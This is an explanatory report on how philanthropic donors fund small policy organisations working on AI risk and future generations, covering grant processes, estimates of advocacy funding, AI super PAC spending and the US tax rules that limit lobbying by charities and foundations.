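# Philanthropic funding of small policy organisations working on AI and future generations

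## Who gives the money and what small policy organisations do with it

Small policy organisations try to change what governments do about one problem or a few related ones. Some work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a pathogen, or a company losing control of a system that acts on its own. Others want governments to give more weight to people who will live decades or centuries from now. Both kinds depend mainly on donations, and most of the money comes from a few large donors, many of whom have ties to the same philanthropic movement. For years those donors readily funded research but gave little to groups trying to get policies adopted, especially if the group was new.

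### Research, advocacy and lobbying

Policy research means analysing policy questions without trying to persuade decision-makers, for example by comparing the ways a government could make AI companies report serious accidents. Policy advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to persuade decision-makers to adopt it. The same researchers would be doing advocacy if they visited a minister's advisers to explain why reporting should be compulsory. Lobbying is the part of advocacy that involves asking legislators or officials, directly or through the public, to act on particular legislation, for example by voting for a named accident-reporting bill. A policy ask is the specific measure that an advocate requests.

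Legal definitions of lobbying vary by country and can be narrower than the everyday meaning. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets out one test, for charities that opt into a spending limit on lobbying. A message to a legislator counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public must also encourage people to act, for instance by giving them a legislator's telephone number. Under this test, a charity is lobbying if it sends members of Congress a position letter on a pending bill, but not if it gives a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems that takes no view on any bill or legislative proposal.

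Research and lobbying are hardest to tell apart in reports written for legislators' staff. Suppose a charity writes a report on AI accidents. If the report takes no view on legislation, it is research, even if the charity delivers it to every office in Congress. If it concludes that a pending bill should pass, it looks like lobbying, but US rules exempt nonpartisan analysis. According to Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*, charities need not count the cost of truly educational materials as lobbying, even if those materials express a view on legislation. But if the charity then mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators, what it spent on the report in the previous six months can become lobbying expenditure. A donor who paid for the report as research could not have told from reading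 it whether the money would end up supporting research or lobbying.

### What the staff do all day

A small policy organisation might have a director, three or four other staff, and a yearly budget in the hundreds of thousands of dollars or pounds, most of which goes on salaries. Much of the work is meetings. Legislators' aides cover many subjects at once, so an advocate often has to persuade an aide that AI deserves any attention before asking for a specific policy. Staff also hold briefings to make that case to a roomful of aides at a time. If an office likes an idea, the organisation may draft a bill or suggest changes to one the office has already drafted. Staff also respond to consultations, in which a government department invites comments before it makes rules.

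Little of this has to be lobbying under US law. The IRS, the federal tax agency, allows charities to hold educational meetings and hand out educational materials on public policy, such as a briefing on how AI affects jobs, without counting either as lobbying. Sending an agency a letter that proposes rules for carrying out a law already passed is not lobbying either; the Code of Federal Regulations gives the licensing of day care as an example. Sending a legislator a draft bill with a request to introduce it is lobbying. A meeting may or may not be lobbying, depending on whether the advocate takes a position on a particular bill. An organisation could therefore spend nearly all its time on advocacy and only a small part of its budget on lobbying.

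### Why future generations and AI risk share donors

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that people's welfare matters just as much if they live in a later century, and that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. On this view, an event that ended civilisation or permanently damaged it would do much more harm than the immediate deaths, and even slightly lowering the chance of such an event could do a great deal of good. Many longtermists think that advanced AI could cause such an event.

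Future people cannot vote, lobby or give to a campaign, and politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to spend money on them. Anyone who accepts the moral argument therefore has grounds to pay living advocates to act on future people's behalf. One worry is that nobody can check whether these advocates represent future people correctly. That worry is weaker for policies aimed at preventing extinction than for those that assume particular tastes or values, because future people must exist before they can want anything else.

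The donors came to this cause mostly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), effective altruists start from the premise that it is worth spending now to reduce the suffering of people in the future, and so argue for work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The concern with AI is older than the movement. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, begin its history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligent system might wipe people out. Private donors supported a small circle of such researchers,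 which increasingly overlapped with effective altruism from the early 2010s.

However, people can worry about AI without being longtermists. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, thinks that AI could cause catastrophic harm to people alive today, within about 15 years. AI and future generations share donors partly because of personal connections, and sharing them has become less comfortable for groups that work on future generations in general. The Long-Term Future Fund once described its purpose as addressing global catastrophic risks, advocating longtermist ideas and helping future generations to flourish. By its last few years, most of its grants concerned AI, and the fund replacing it has AI in its name.

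### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directs the giving of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and increasingly advises other donors. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, more than ten times the figure for any of the specialist funds below. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says the AI work aims to find out what the most advanced systems can do, develop technical and policy safeguards, and train people to work on safety and governance. Think tanks come under the second of these aims. Tuna does not mention lobbying, though Coefficient can fund it.

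Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, had a similar slant. Under "policy development", Coefficient wanted policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. Applicants could seek money for research, training, general support of an existing organisation, or "other projects", which Coefficient expected to succeed less often. A new group that mainly tried to persuade legislators would probably not have fitted easily into any of these categories.

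The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and worked on a much smaller scale. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and averaging roughly $42,000 each. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million and a full-time team. The new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, and it plans to take applications from anyone at any time.

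The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The rounds are expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. A panel of "recommenders" estimates how much good each additional dollar would do if given to each applicant, and an algorithm turns the estimates into grants. Tallinn's priorities are unusually close to policy proposals. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, they include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI and off-switches. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026 with money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz, uses the same method as SFF, and its rounds are planned for every three months.

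The Future of Life Institute is both a funder and an advocacy organisation, best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Later that year, it joined Tallinn in financing a grant round, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced.

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mainly advises wealthy people on where to give. It also runs private funds and sends reports on them only to donors, which it says lets it support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". That could suit policy work, much of which depends on private conversations. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to ordinary donors, is closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they earn from selling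 their companies. It researches charities for them and runs a fund for global catastrophic risks.

Older foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, fund work on AI's current harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. Campos and Schiff treat this as a separate field, usually called AI ethics, and note that it has been unusually successful with governments, whose AI strategies very often have long sections on ethics. The fields overlap on questions such as independent auditing of AI systems, so some policy groups could in principle apply to both sets of donors. Tuna told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that bias and job disruption deserve attention but that Coefficient can contribute more on the risks of increasingly capable systems.

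### A grant from application to renewal

Take three people in Washington who want Congress to make AI companies report serious accidents, and who need $300,000 for their first year.

Most Coefficient Giving grants begin without an application. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a member of staff picks out a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Coefficient holds open calls only occasionally. When it closed its call on AI governance, it moved staff time towards looking for gaps itself, so three unknown people would now need an introduction. Applying to the call would have taken them an hour's work on a first form, with a reply within about three weeks, though usually without feedback. Coefficient warned that new organisations with several objectives would typically be out of scope, and a single well-defined project had a better chance.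 It also preferred to leave projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders, so a project run by the three would have been only just large enough.

A small policy organisation's legal form can rule it out for funding before anyone reads its plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund considers a nonprofit only if it has charity status or is hosted by an existing charity, known as a "fiscal sponsor". After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds prioritised registered charities over other applicants to its Long-Term Future Fund, according to its *Evaluation Process Update*. Charity status suits lobbying groups poorly because US law limits how much a charity may lobby. Lightcone Commons also accepts social welfare organisations, which may lobby without limit.

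The funder then checks whether the applicants and their plan are good enough. Coefficient Giving says that an investigation typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Its criteria for AI governance included a plausible account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, a track record and good strategic judgement. A new group has little track record to show, and even an established group's best evidence may be a private conversation with an aide who doesn't want to be quoted.

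Coefficient Giving also expected applicants to identify the main ways their project could leave its cause worse off than if nobody had funded it. Some funders include this risk in their scoring. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which shares managers with the LTFF, is one example. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, fund managers rate each proposal from -5 to +5, and it passes if the average exceeds a threshold of probably 2.5 to 3. Suppose three managers give the accident-reporting campaign a 4, and a fourth gives it -3 because they fear it will set one party against AI regulation. The campaign averages 2.25 and fails, while a study with scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4 averages 3.5 and is funded. Averaging scores this way makes it harder to fund proposals that divide fund managers, as policy proposals often do.

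If the investigator still favours the grant, senior staff at Coefficient usually decide within a week or two. If they approve it, Coefficient recommends the grant to a separate body, which carries out legal checks and pays the money. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists several such bodies, including the Good Ventures Foundation and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go through.

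Legal and reputational worries may matter more than that figure suggests, because they can take effect long before a proposal is rejected. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explains that many of the most exciting grants were awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Some were legally complex, including grants for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy, and others put the charity's reputation at risk. Over time, the manager let what the charity could handle influence which grants to consider at all. Proposals lost this way are not recorded as rejections, so nobody can count them.

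If the three get their money, someone at Coefficient will probably ask for news every six months or so, and a grant that involves lobbying may also require formal reports. First grants for AI governance typically ran for one or two years. Before renewing a grant, Coefficient investigates again, concentrating on progress since the last investigation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes past grantees apply again, usually to a different set of recommenders, and a round takes six to eight months. To avoid a gap in funding, a group with one year's money from SFF would have to apply again four to six months after the first payment arrived, when its bill might not yet have a sponsor.

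## How much money reaches policy advocacy

Nobody keeps a full account of what donors give to policy advocacy on AI. The public estimates come from advocates who read funders' published grants and guessed at the rest. These estimates suggest that advocacy got about $20 million in 2025, or a few per cent of spending on AI safety. One new advocacy group said it had raised four times that amount by the end of June 2026.

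### Where the $20 million figure comes from

In 2025, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had closed for lack of money, tried to estimate advocacy's share of AI safety funding. The estimate covers "direct" advocacy, roughly the work of 501(c)(4) organisations, which are social welfare groups that may lobby without limit. Gifts to these groups are harder to make, partly because they are not tax-deductible.

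Less than 2% of publicly listed grants seemed to go to policy advocacy. Coefficient Giving had listed one grant to a 501(c)(4), Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had funded several 501(c)(4)s, including the Center for AI Policy. The Future of Life Institute had recently funded Encode, which campaigns for AI laws in Congress and the states. Founders Pledge excluded 501(c)(4)s, and the Long-Term Future Fund appeared never to have funded one.

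Public lists leave out private grants and gifts from individuals. Allowing for these, the former employee was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funders suggested 1% to 10%, with 2.5% as a best guess. Total spending on AI safety was also uncertain, between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million. Multiplying the two best guesses gives $20 million a year.

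Combining the low ends of the wider ranges gives $4 million a year, and combining the high ends gives $300 million. The 2.5% is one unnamed person's impression, and the former employee admitted not having fully done the calculations. The estimate's author had also just lost a job in advocacy for lack of funding. Still, even at the top of the range, at least 85% of the money goes to other things.

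Advocacy's true share of funding is probably higher than its published share, because funders don't publish every grant. Oliver Habryka, who has managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, has said that funders often keep policy grants unpublished. Some funders say they might not report grants for political advocacy, and Longview Philanthropy doesn't seem to list most of its grants. If funders hide advocacy grants more often than research grants, public lists will understate advocacy's share. For example, if they published all their research grants but only half of their advocacy grants by value, a published share of 2% would mean a true share of about 4%.

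Gifts from individuals could matter even more. The Future of Life Institute, which has its own 501(c)(4), received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That gift would not appear on any grantmaker's list of grants.

The definition of advocacy matters at least as much. Charities may argue for policies in public, and several do little else. PauseAI US, for example, campaigns for a treaty to stop the development of AI more capable than people. A count limited to 501(c)(4)s misses this work, so it is closer to a measure of lobbying groups than of advocacy as a whole.

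Advocacy's share looks larger when measured by staff. The Center for AI Policy's former director estimated that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and the former employee thought five to one was more realistic. By these estimates, advocates would make up between a sixth and a quarter of the people in AI governance. This is compatible with the 2.5% figure because AI governance is only one part of AI safety, and much of the money goes to technical research. If governance received a fifth of all AI safety spending, and a quarter of that paid for advocacy, advocacy would receive 5% of AI safety spending.

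### Coefficient Giving's 158 grants

In 2026, a writer urging donors to support lobbying made a narrower count using Coefficient Giving's public database. The database appeared to contain 158 grants from its AI programme for 2025, and the writer found that three of them, just under 2%, were for policy work. That share is similar to the one in the 2025 estimate. The three grants went to RAND, a large research institute; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; and Training for Good, for a policy fellowship.

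The count was too low because the writer had searched the database for the word "policy". A reader pointed out five more grants, each above $1 million, to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These bring the total to eight, or 5%, and the reader suspected there were others.

However, most of the additions pay for research or journalism. Global Shield is the clearest exception, since its grant was for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The writer replied that all five recipients seemed to be charities, and that the search had mainly been for 501(c)(4)s. The only sizeable grant to a 501(c)(4) was the $3 million that Coefficient gave Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

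Grant counts also leave out the size of each grant. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which works on technical safety. MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers, received nearly $40 million that year. Each grant was larger than the $20 million estimated for all direct advocacy. Publicly available information suggests that in 2025 Coefficient funded a fair amount of policy research and some advocacy by charities, but gave little or nothing to organisations set up to lobby.

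### Comparisons with industry lobbying

The same writer contrasted the AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025, put at more than $100 million, with $310,000 for "the biggest AI safety c4". That is a ratio of over 300 to one. The figures behind it count different things:

| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $92 million | First three quarters of 2025 | Outside lobbying firms' income from work on AI-related issues |
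| $36 million | First half of 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects by eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies |
| $310,000 | All of 2025 | Lobbying by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a single 501(c)(4) |

The $100 million seems to come from the income of outside lobbying firms. At the same pace, they would have earned a little over $120 million by the end of the year. But federal disclosure rules make it hard to tell how much of that was for AI. A lobbying firm reports its total income from each client every quarter and lists the issues it worked on, without dividing the money among them. If a software company pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on AI, tax and immigration, counting the whole fee would overstate spending on AI lobbying.

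The clients also included organisations that were not AI companies. More than 500 organisations lobbied the White House and Congress on AI in the first half of 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that over a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI and that the great majority worked for corporate interests. Most of the $92 million was therefore probably business money, though some may have come from businesses that buy AI and want its makers regulated.

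The $310,000 is one organisation's spending on lobbying, not its whole budget or the total spent on lobbying for AI safety. Encode, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobby, and the last of these reportedly had the largest team in 2025. For both companies and advocates, federal lobbying reports leave out advertising aimed at the public and work in state legislatures.

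Comparing the $20 million estimate for all direct advocacy with the $120 million for the lobbying firms would bring the ratio down to six to one. This comparison understates the gap because the $20 million includes events and reports that don't count as lobbying, while the $120 million leaves out companies' own lobbyists. The true ratio is probably between six and 300 to one. Companies can afford to lobby over a single clause. In October 2025, the Senate passed a measure requiring chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". Nvidia lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators then dropped it. Other pressures may have contributed, but few safety groups could have paid for a comparable campaign.

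### Super PACs and Public First Action

Much more money came in for the 2026 midterms, most visibly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

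Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.6 million in spending across 50 races, out of $80.8 million that the network's super PACs had raised. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April the network's organisers were claiming over $140 million for the super PAC and its affiliates. Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to name its donors.

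Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, lead its super PACs. Its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million on races by 1 December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $7.9 million for the Republican arm. Together they spent about $26 million, or 70% of what Leading the Future's network spent. The two sides' spending was therefore much closer in elections than in lobbying. In late June the safety side was ahead, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026), which also include other committees.

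Public First spent more than half of its $26 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's main AI safety bill and was running in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives. Its Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million opposing him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

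These totals leave out a lot of political money. Transformer's tracker covers only federal elections, as its *About This Tracker* explains, so it excludes the $65 million Meta planned to put into super PACs backing candidates for state office. The totals also exclude advertisements about AI policy that do not support or oppose a candidate.

Policy advocacy here means trying to persuade decision-makers, so it excludes election spending, which changes who they are. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) organisation behind the Public First super PACs, does both. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, gave $20 million of this in February. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, which would take Public First Action's total past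 $100 million.

Neither of Anthropic's gifts may be used to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that many news outlets had assumed the first gift would pay for campaign advertisements, and that the restriction became public only after a reporter asked about it. Anthropic's staff can still give their own money, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs.

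By the end of September, Public First Action had given about $24 million to the three super PACs in its network, based on the donations that Transformer lists. If the group has received everything it announced, about three-quarters of its money, or $75 million, was left for other work. One of its advertisements praised Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, and told voters to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". This is advocacy by any ordinary definition, and spending the full $75 million on it would be nearly four times the 2025 estimate for the whole field.

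Advocacy for AI safety probably now gets more than $20 million a year, but nearly all of the traceable increase went to one organisation, whose leaders already had inside knowledge of Congress. That organisation's $75 million would cover the first year of 250 campaigns like the $300,000 one for accident reporting. Part of the money came from Anthropic, an AI company with its own interest in the rules. Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic wants policies that would help its business.

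### What AI company shares could add

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. But Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The fund could presumably still support policy research, while groups that mainly lobby will have to seek money from the founders and employees instead.

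Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith in September that new giving could reach "$40-ish billion dollars a year". He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would be $37 billion.

Giving may well fall short of Ransohoff's figure. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, a guide by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that the new donors will pay out at rates closer to the minimum than the maximum. US private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their assets a year, and paying out at that rate would halve that figure to $18.5 billion. The assets could also shrink. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent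 scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' share prices.

The amount reaching advocacy also depends on how donors divide their giving. If they gave $40 billion a year, put 10% of it into AI safety and kept advocacy's share at 2.5%, advocacy would receive:

$40 billion × 10% × 2.5% = $100 million a year

If the total is $18.5 billion, with 5% going to AI safety and 1% of that to advocacy, advocacy receives about $9 million. If the total is $40 billion, with 20% going to AI safety and 10% of that to advocacy, it receives $800 million. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, because most of the donors haven't yet decided what to support.

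Some early gifts have gone to other causes. AI workers together gave $40 million to help farm animals after hearing about the subject on a technology podcast (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). Funding for AI policy may not grow in proportion to Coefficient's giving either. Coefficient directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and Smith found it on track for $2 billion in 2026. But it set aside $1 billion of its 2026 giving for charities recommended by GiveWell, which concentrates on global health.

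Small policy groups have few obvious ways to get the new money. Coefficient has called for people to found new organisations, but its AI governance programme has preferred to leave the smallest projects to other funders. The Transformative AI Fund does make small grants, though it started with only enough money for about three campaigns like the accident-reporting one. Individual donors could give directly if they knew which groups to trust. Even then, the usual channels for large gifts, such as private foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes, often can't or won't fund a 501(c)(4).

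## How tax and charity law steer donors away from lobbying

US law forbids private foundations to pay for lobbying, but they may support charities that lobby. Individuals may fund any group, although a gift to a 501(c)(4) costs them more because they can't deduct it. Many funders and charities do less than the law allows, so legal limits explain only part of the shortage of money for lobbying.

### How much a charity may lobby

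A 501(c)(3) can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the tax code doesn't define. In 1955, a federal appeals court held that less than 5% of a charity's time and effort wasn't substantial, but a later court preferred to look at all the circumstances. Drawing on their experience as lawyers for nonprofits, Fei and Gorovitz (2019) report in *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying* that this uncertainty makes many charities afraid to lobby at all.

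Most charities can replace the vague test with a spending limit by filing a one-page form. This is the 501(h) expenditure test, named after a section of the tax code. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the limit may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators, as Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026) explains. For a charity that spends $1 million a year, the sums are:

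($500,000 × 20%) + ($500,000 × 15%) = $175,000 for all lobbying

$175,000 × 25% = $43,750 for grassroots lobbying

The same formula gives these limits for charities of other sizes:

| Yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $60,000 | 20% | $15,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
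| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

The scale lets small charities spend the largest share of their budgets on lobbying. If the three people campaigning for AI accident reports set up a charity and spent $300,000 a year, one of them could lobby for roughly three days a week. A charity that spent $1 million a year, including $215,000 on lobbying, would exceed its limit by $40,000 and owe a 25% tax on that excess, or $10,000. It would lose its tax exemption only if it went well over the limit across a four-year period.

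Charities can also do a lot that doesn't count towards the limit. If a legislative committee asks a charity in writing for advice on a bill, the charity can give its opinion without using any of its allowance. Fei and Gorovitz point out that a charity can arrange to be asked. A charity with allowance to spare can also grant money to a 501(c)(4) for a specific project that includes lobbying. The $1 million charity could spend $50,000 on its own lobbying and grant $125,000 to the 501(c)(4), which could save the money for a later year.

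A charity can lobby only with money that its donors allow it to spend that way. Fei and Gorovitz find that many charities lobby less than they legally could, partly because their grants come with restrictions.

### Private foundations

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and gives most of it away as grants. If it spends money on lobbying, it owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the mistake. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe tax personally. The IRS sometimes pursues these taxes. In *Parks v. Commissioner* (2015), a U.S. Tax Court case, it sought them from a foundation and its manager over $639,073 spent on radio messages.

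A foundation owes the same tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, which means agreeing with the charity, orally or in writing, that the money will pay for it. But a foundation may give a charity general support, which the charity can spend as it chooses. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it is trying to change a state's mental health laws. The foundation owes no tax on a general support grant, even if the charity later spends it on that campaign.

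A foundation may also fund a project that includes lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the part of the budget set aside for other work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation can give $180,000 without owing tax, but if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000.

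The limit applies to each foundation separately. If the accident-reporting campaign budgeted $60,000 of its $300,000 for lobbying, one foundation could give up to $240,000. Two foundations could give $150,000 each and cover the whole budget, including the lobbying. Each foundation could rely on the charity's budget unless it had reason to doubt the figures.

Many foundations are stricter than the law requires. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) reports that funders often forbid charities to use project grants for lobbying. In a non-binding letter of general information to one charity, the IRS (2004) said that grants to public charities need no such clause. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying What Funders Need Grantees to Know* (2024) calls a ban "unnecessarily restrictive".

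Fei and Gorovitz think foundations hold back because general support requires trust, and many don't know their grantees well enough to give up control over the money. Project grants require checks that some foundations lack the expertise to do. Both problems are probably worse for new organisations, which have no history with the foundation and no past accounts to support their budgets.

Foundations have less freedom with a 501(c)(4). They may fund its charitable work, but they must supervise the grant, and the agreement must forbid lobbying. A foundation could pay a lobbying group to study AI accidents, but not to ask senators to vote for a reporting bill. Fei and Gorovitz say such grants are rare.

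For Coefficient Giving, the law mainly affects which body pays for lobbying. The Good Ventures Foundation can't pay for it, but the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), can.

### Donor-advised funds, employers and individuals

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a charity, known as the sponsor. Donors get their tax deduction when they put money in, and can recommend grants from the account later. The sponsor may freely make grants to most public charities, including ones that lobby. But it owes a 20% tax on a grant to a 501(c)(4) unless the grant has a charitable purpose and the sponsor supervises it, according to the IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023).

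The rules are less clear about whether that purpose can include lobbying. United Philanthropy Forum (2024) asked the government to confirm that payments used for lobbying don't trigger the tax. By May 2026 the government still hadn't issued final rules, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*. Sponsors also have reason to be cautious because money they earmark for lobbying counts towards their own limits. A sponsor that uses the expenditure test can't spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying, even if it handles billions.

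Donors can't take money back out of a donor-advised fund (DAF). An AI company employee who put shares into one before choosing any recipients may therefore have ruled out using them for most support to a 501(c)(4).

Employers decide which gifts to match. Many match only gifts to charities, partly because they can deduct their own contributions, and a company that pays its match through a private foundation has to follow the foundation rules. Since 2026, however, a company can deduct only the part of its charitable giving that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, according to Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*. A company that gives less gets no charitable deduction, so it has no tax reason to prefer charities. Companies can also give directly to a 501(c)(4), as Anthropic did with Public First Action.

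Individuals have the most freedom because they can give to a charity or a 501(c)(4), and since 2015 federal gift tax has not applied to either kind of gift. But unlike a bequest to a charity, a bequest to a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't reduce estate tax. Donors also lose the tax deduction for a gift to a charity if they earmark it for lobbying.

### What a gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor

Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) in 2026. Under a tax law passed in 2025, donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, as Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) sets out. Top-rate taxpayers pay 37% on their highest income, but the law limits the benefit of deductions to 35%. The donor's federal tax saving is therefore:

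0.5% × $5,000,000 = $25,000 that the donor can't deduct

($1,000,000 − $25,000) × 35% = $341,250 saved in tax

$1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750 net cost

A $658,750 gift to a 501(c)(4) would cost the donor the same, because it isn't deductible. To prefer it, the donor must think that each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) would do at least 1.52 times as much good as a deductible dollar. Fei and Gorovitz suggest that 501(c)(4)s ask donors for this smaller sum, which few fundraisers think to do.

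The calculation assumes that the donor itemises deductions, pays the top rate on at least $975,000 of income, and makes no other charitable gifts that year. If other gifts had already used up the $25,000, the $1 million gift would cost $650,000. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) calculates the 35% limit slightly differently in an example, and its method would raise the cost by $500.

State taxes can make a much bigger difference. If the donor's state taxed income at 10% and allowed a full deduction, the charitable gift would cost $100,000 less, and the equivalent gift to a 501(c)(4) would fall to $558,750.

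Giving shares that have risen in value costs the donor less than giving cash, and much of the new AI money is in shares. Suppose the donor gives the charity $1 million of shares that they bought years ago for almost nothing. The donor still saves $341,250 through the deduction and also avoids tax on the gain. Selling the shares would have left the donor with $762,000 after federal tax at the top rate of 23.8%, so the gift costs them $420,750 after the deduction.

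A donor can apparently give shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying tax on the gain either. In testimony to the Senate, the law professor Philip Hackney argued that Congress should start taxing such gifts, which implies that they aren't taxed now. For the same $420,750, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) about $552,000 in shares, but only $420,750 in cash if they sold the shares first.

Smaller donors may get little or no tax advantage from giving to a charity instead of a 501(c)(4). An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 a year to charity gets no federal deduction, because only gifts above 0.5% of income are deductible. People who don't itemise get a small advantage, since they can deduct at most $1,000 of charitable gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple.

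### British charities and grants across borders

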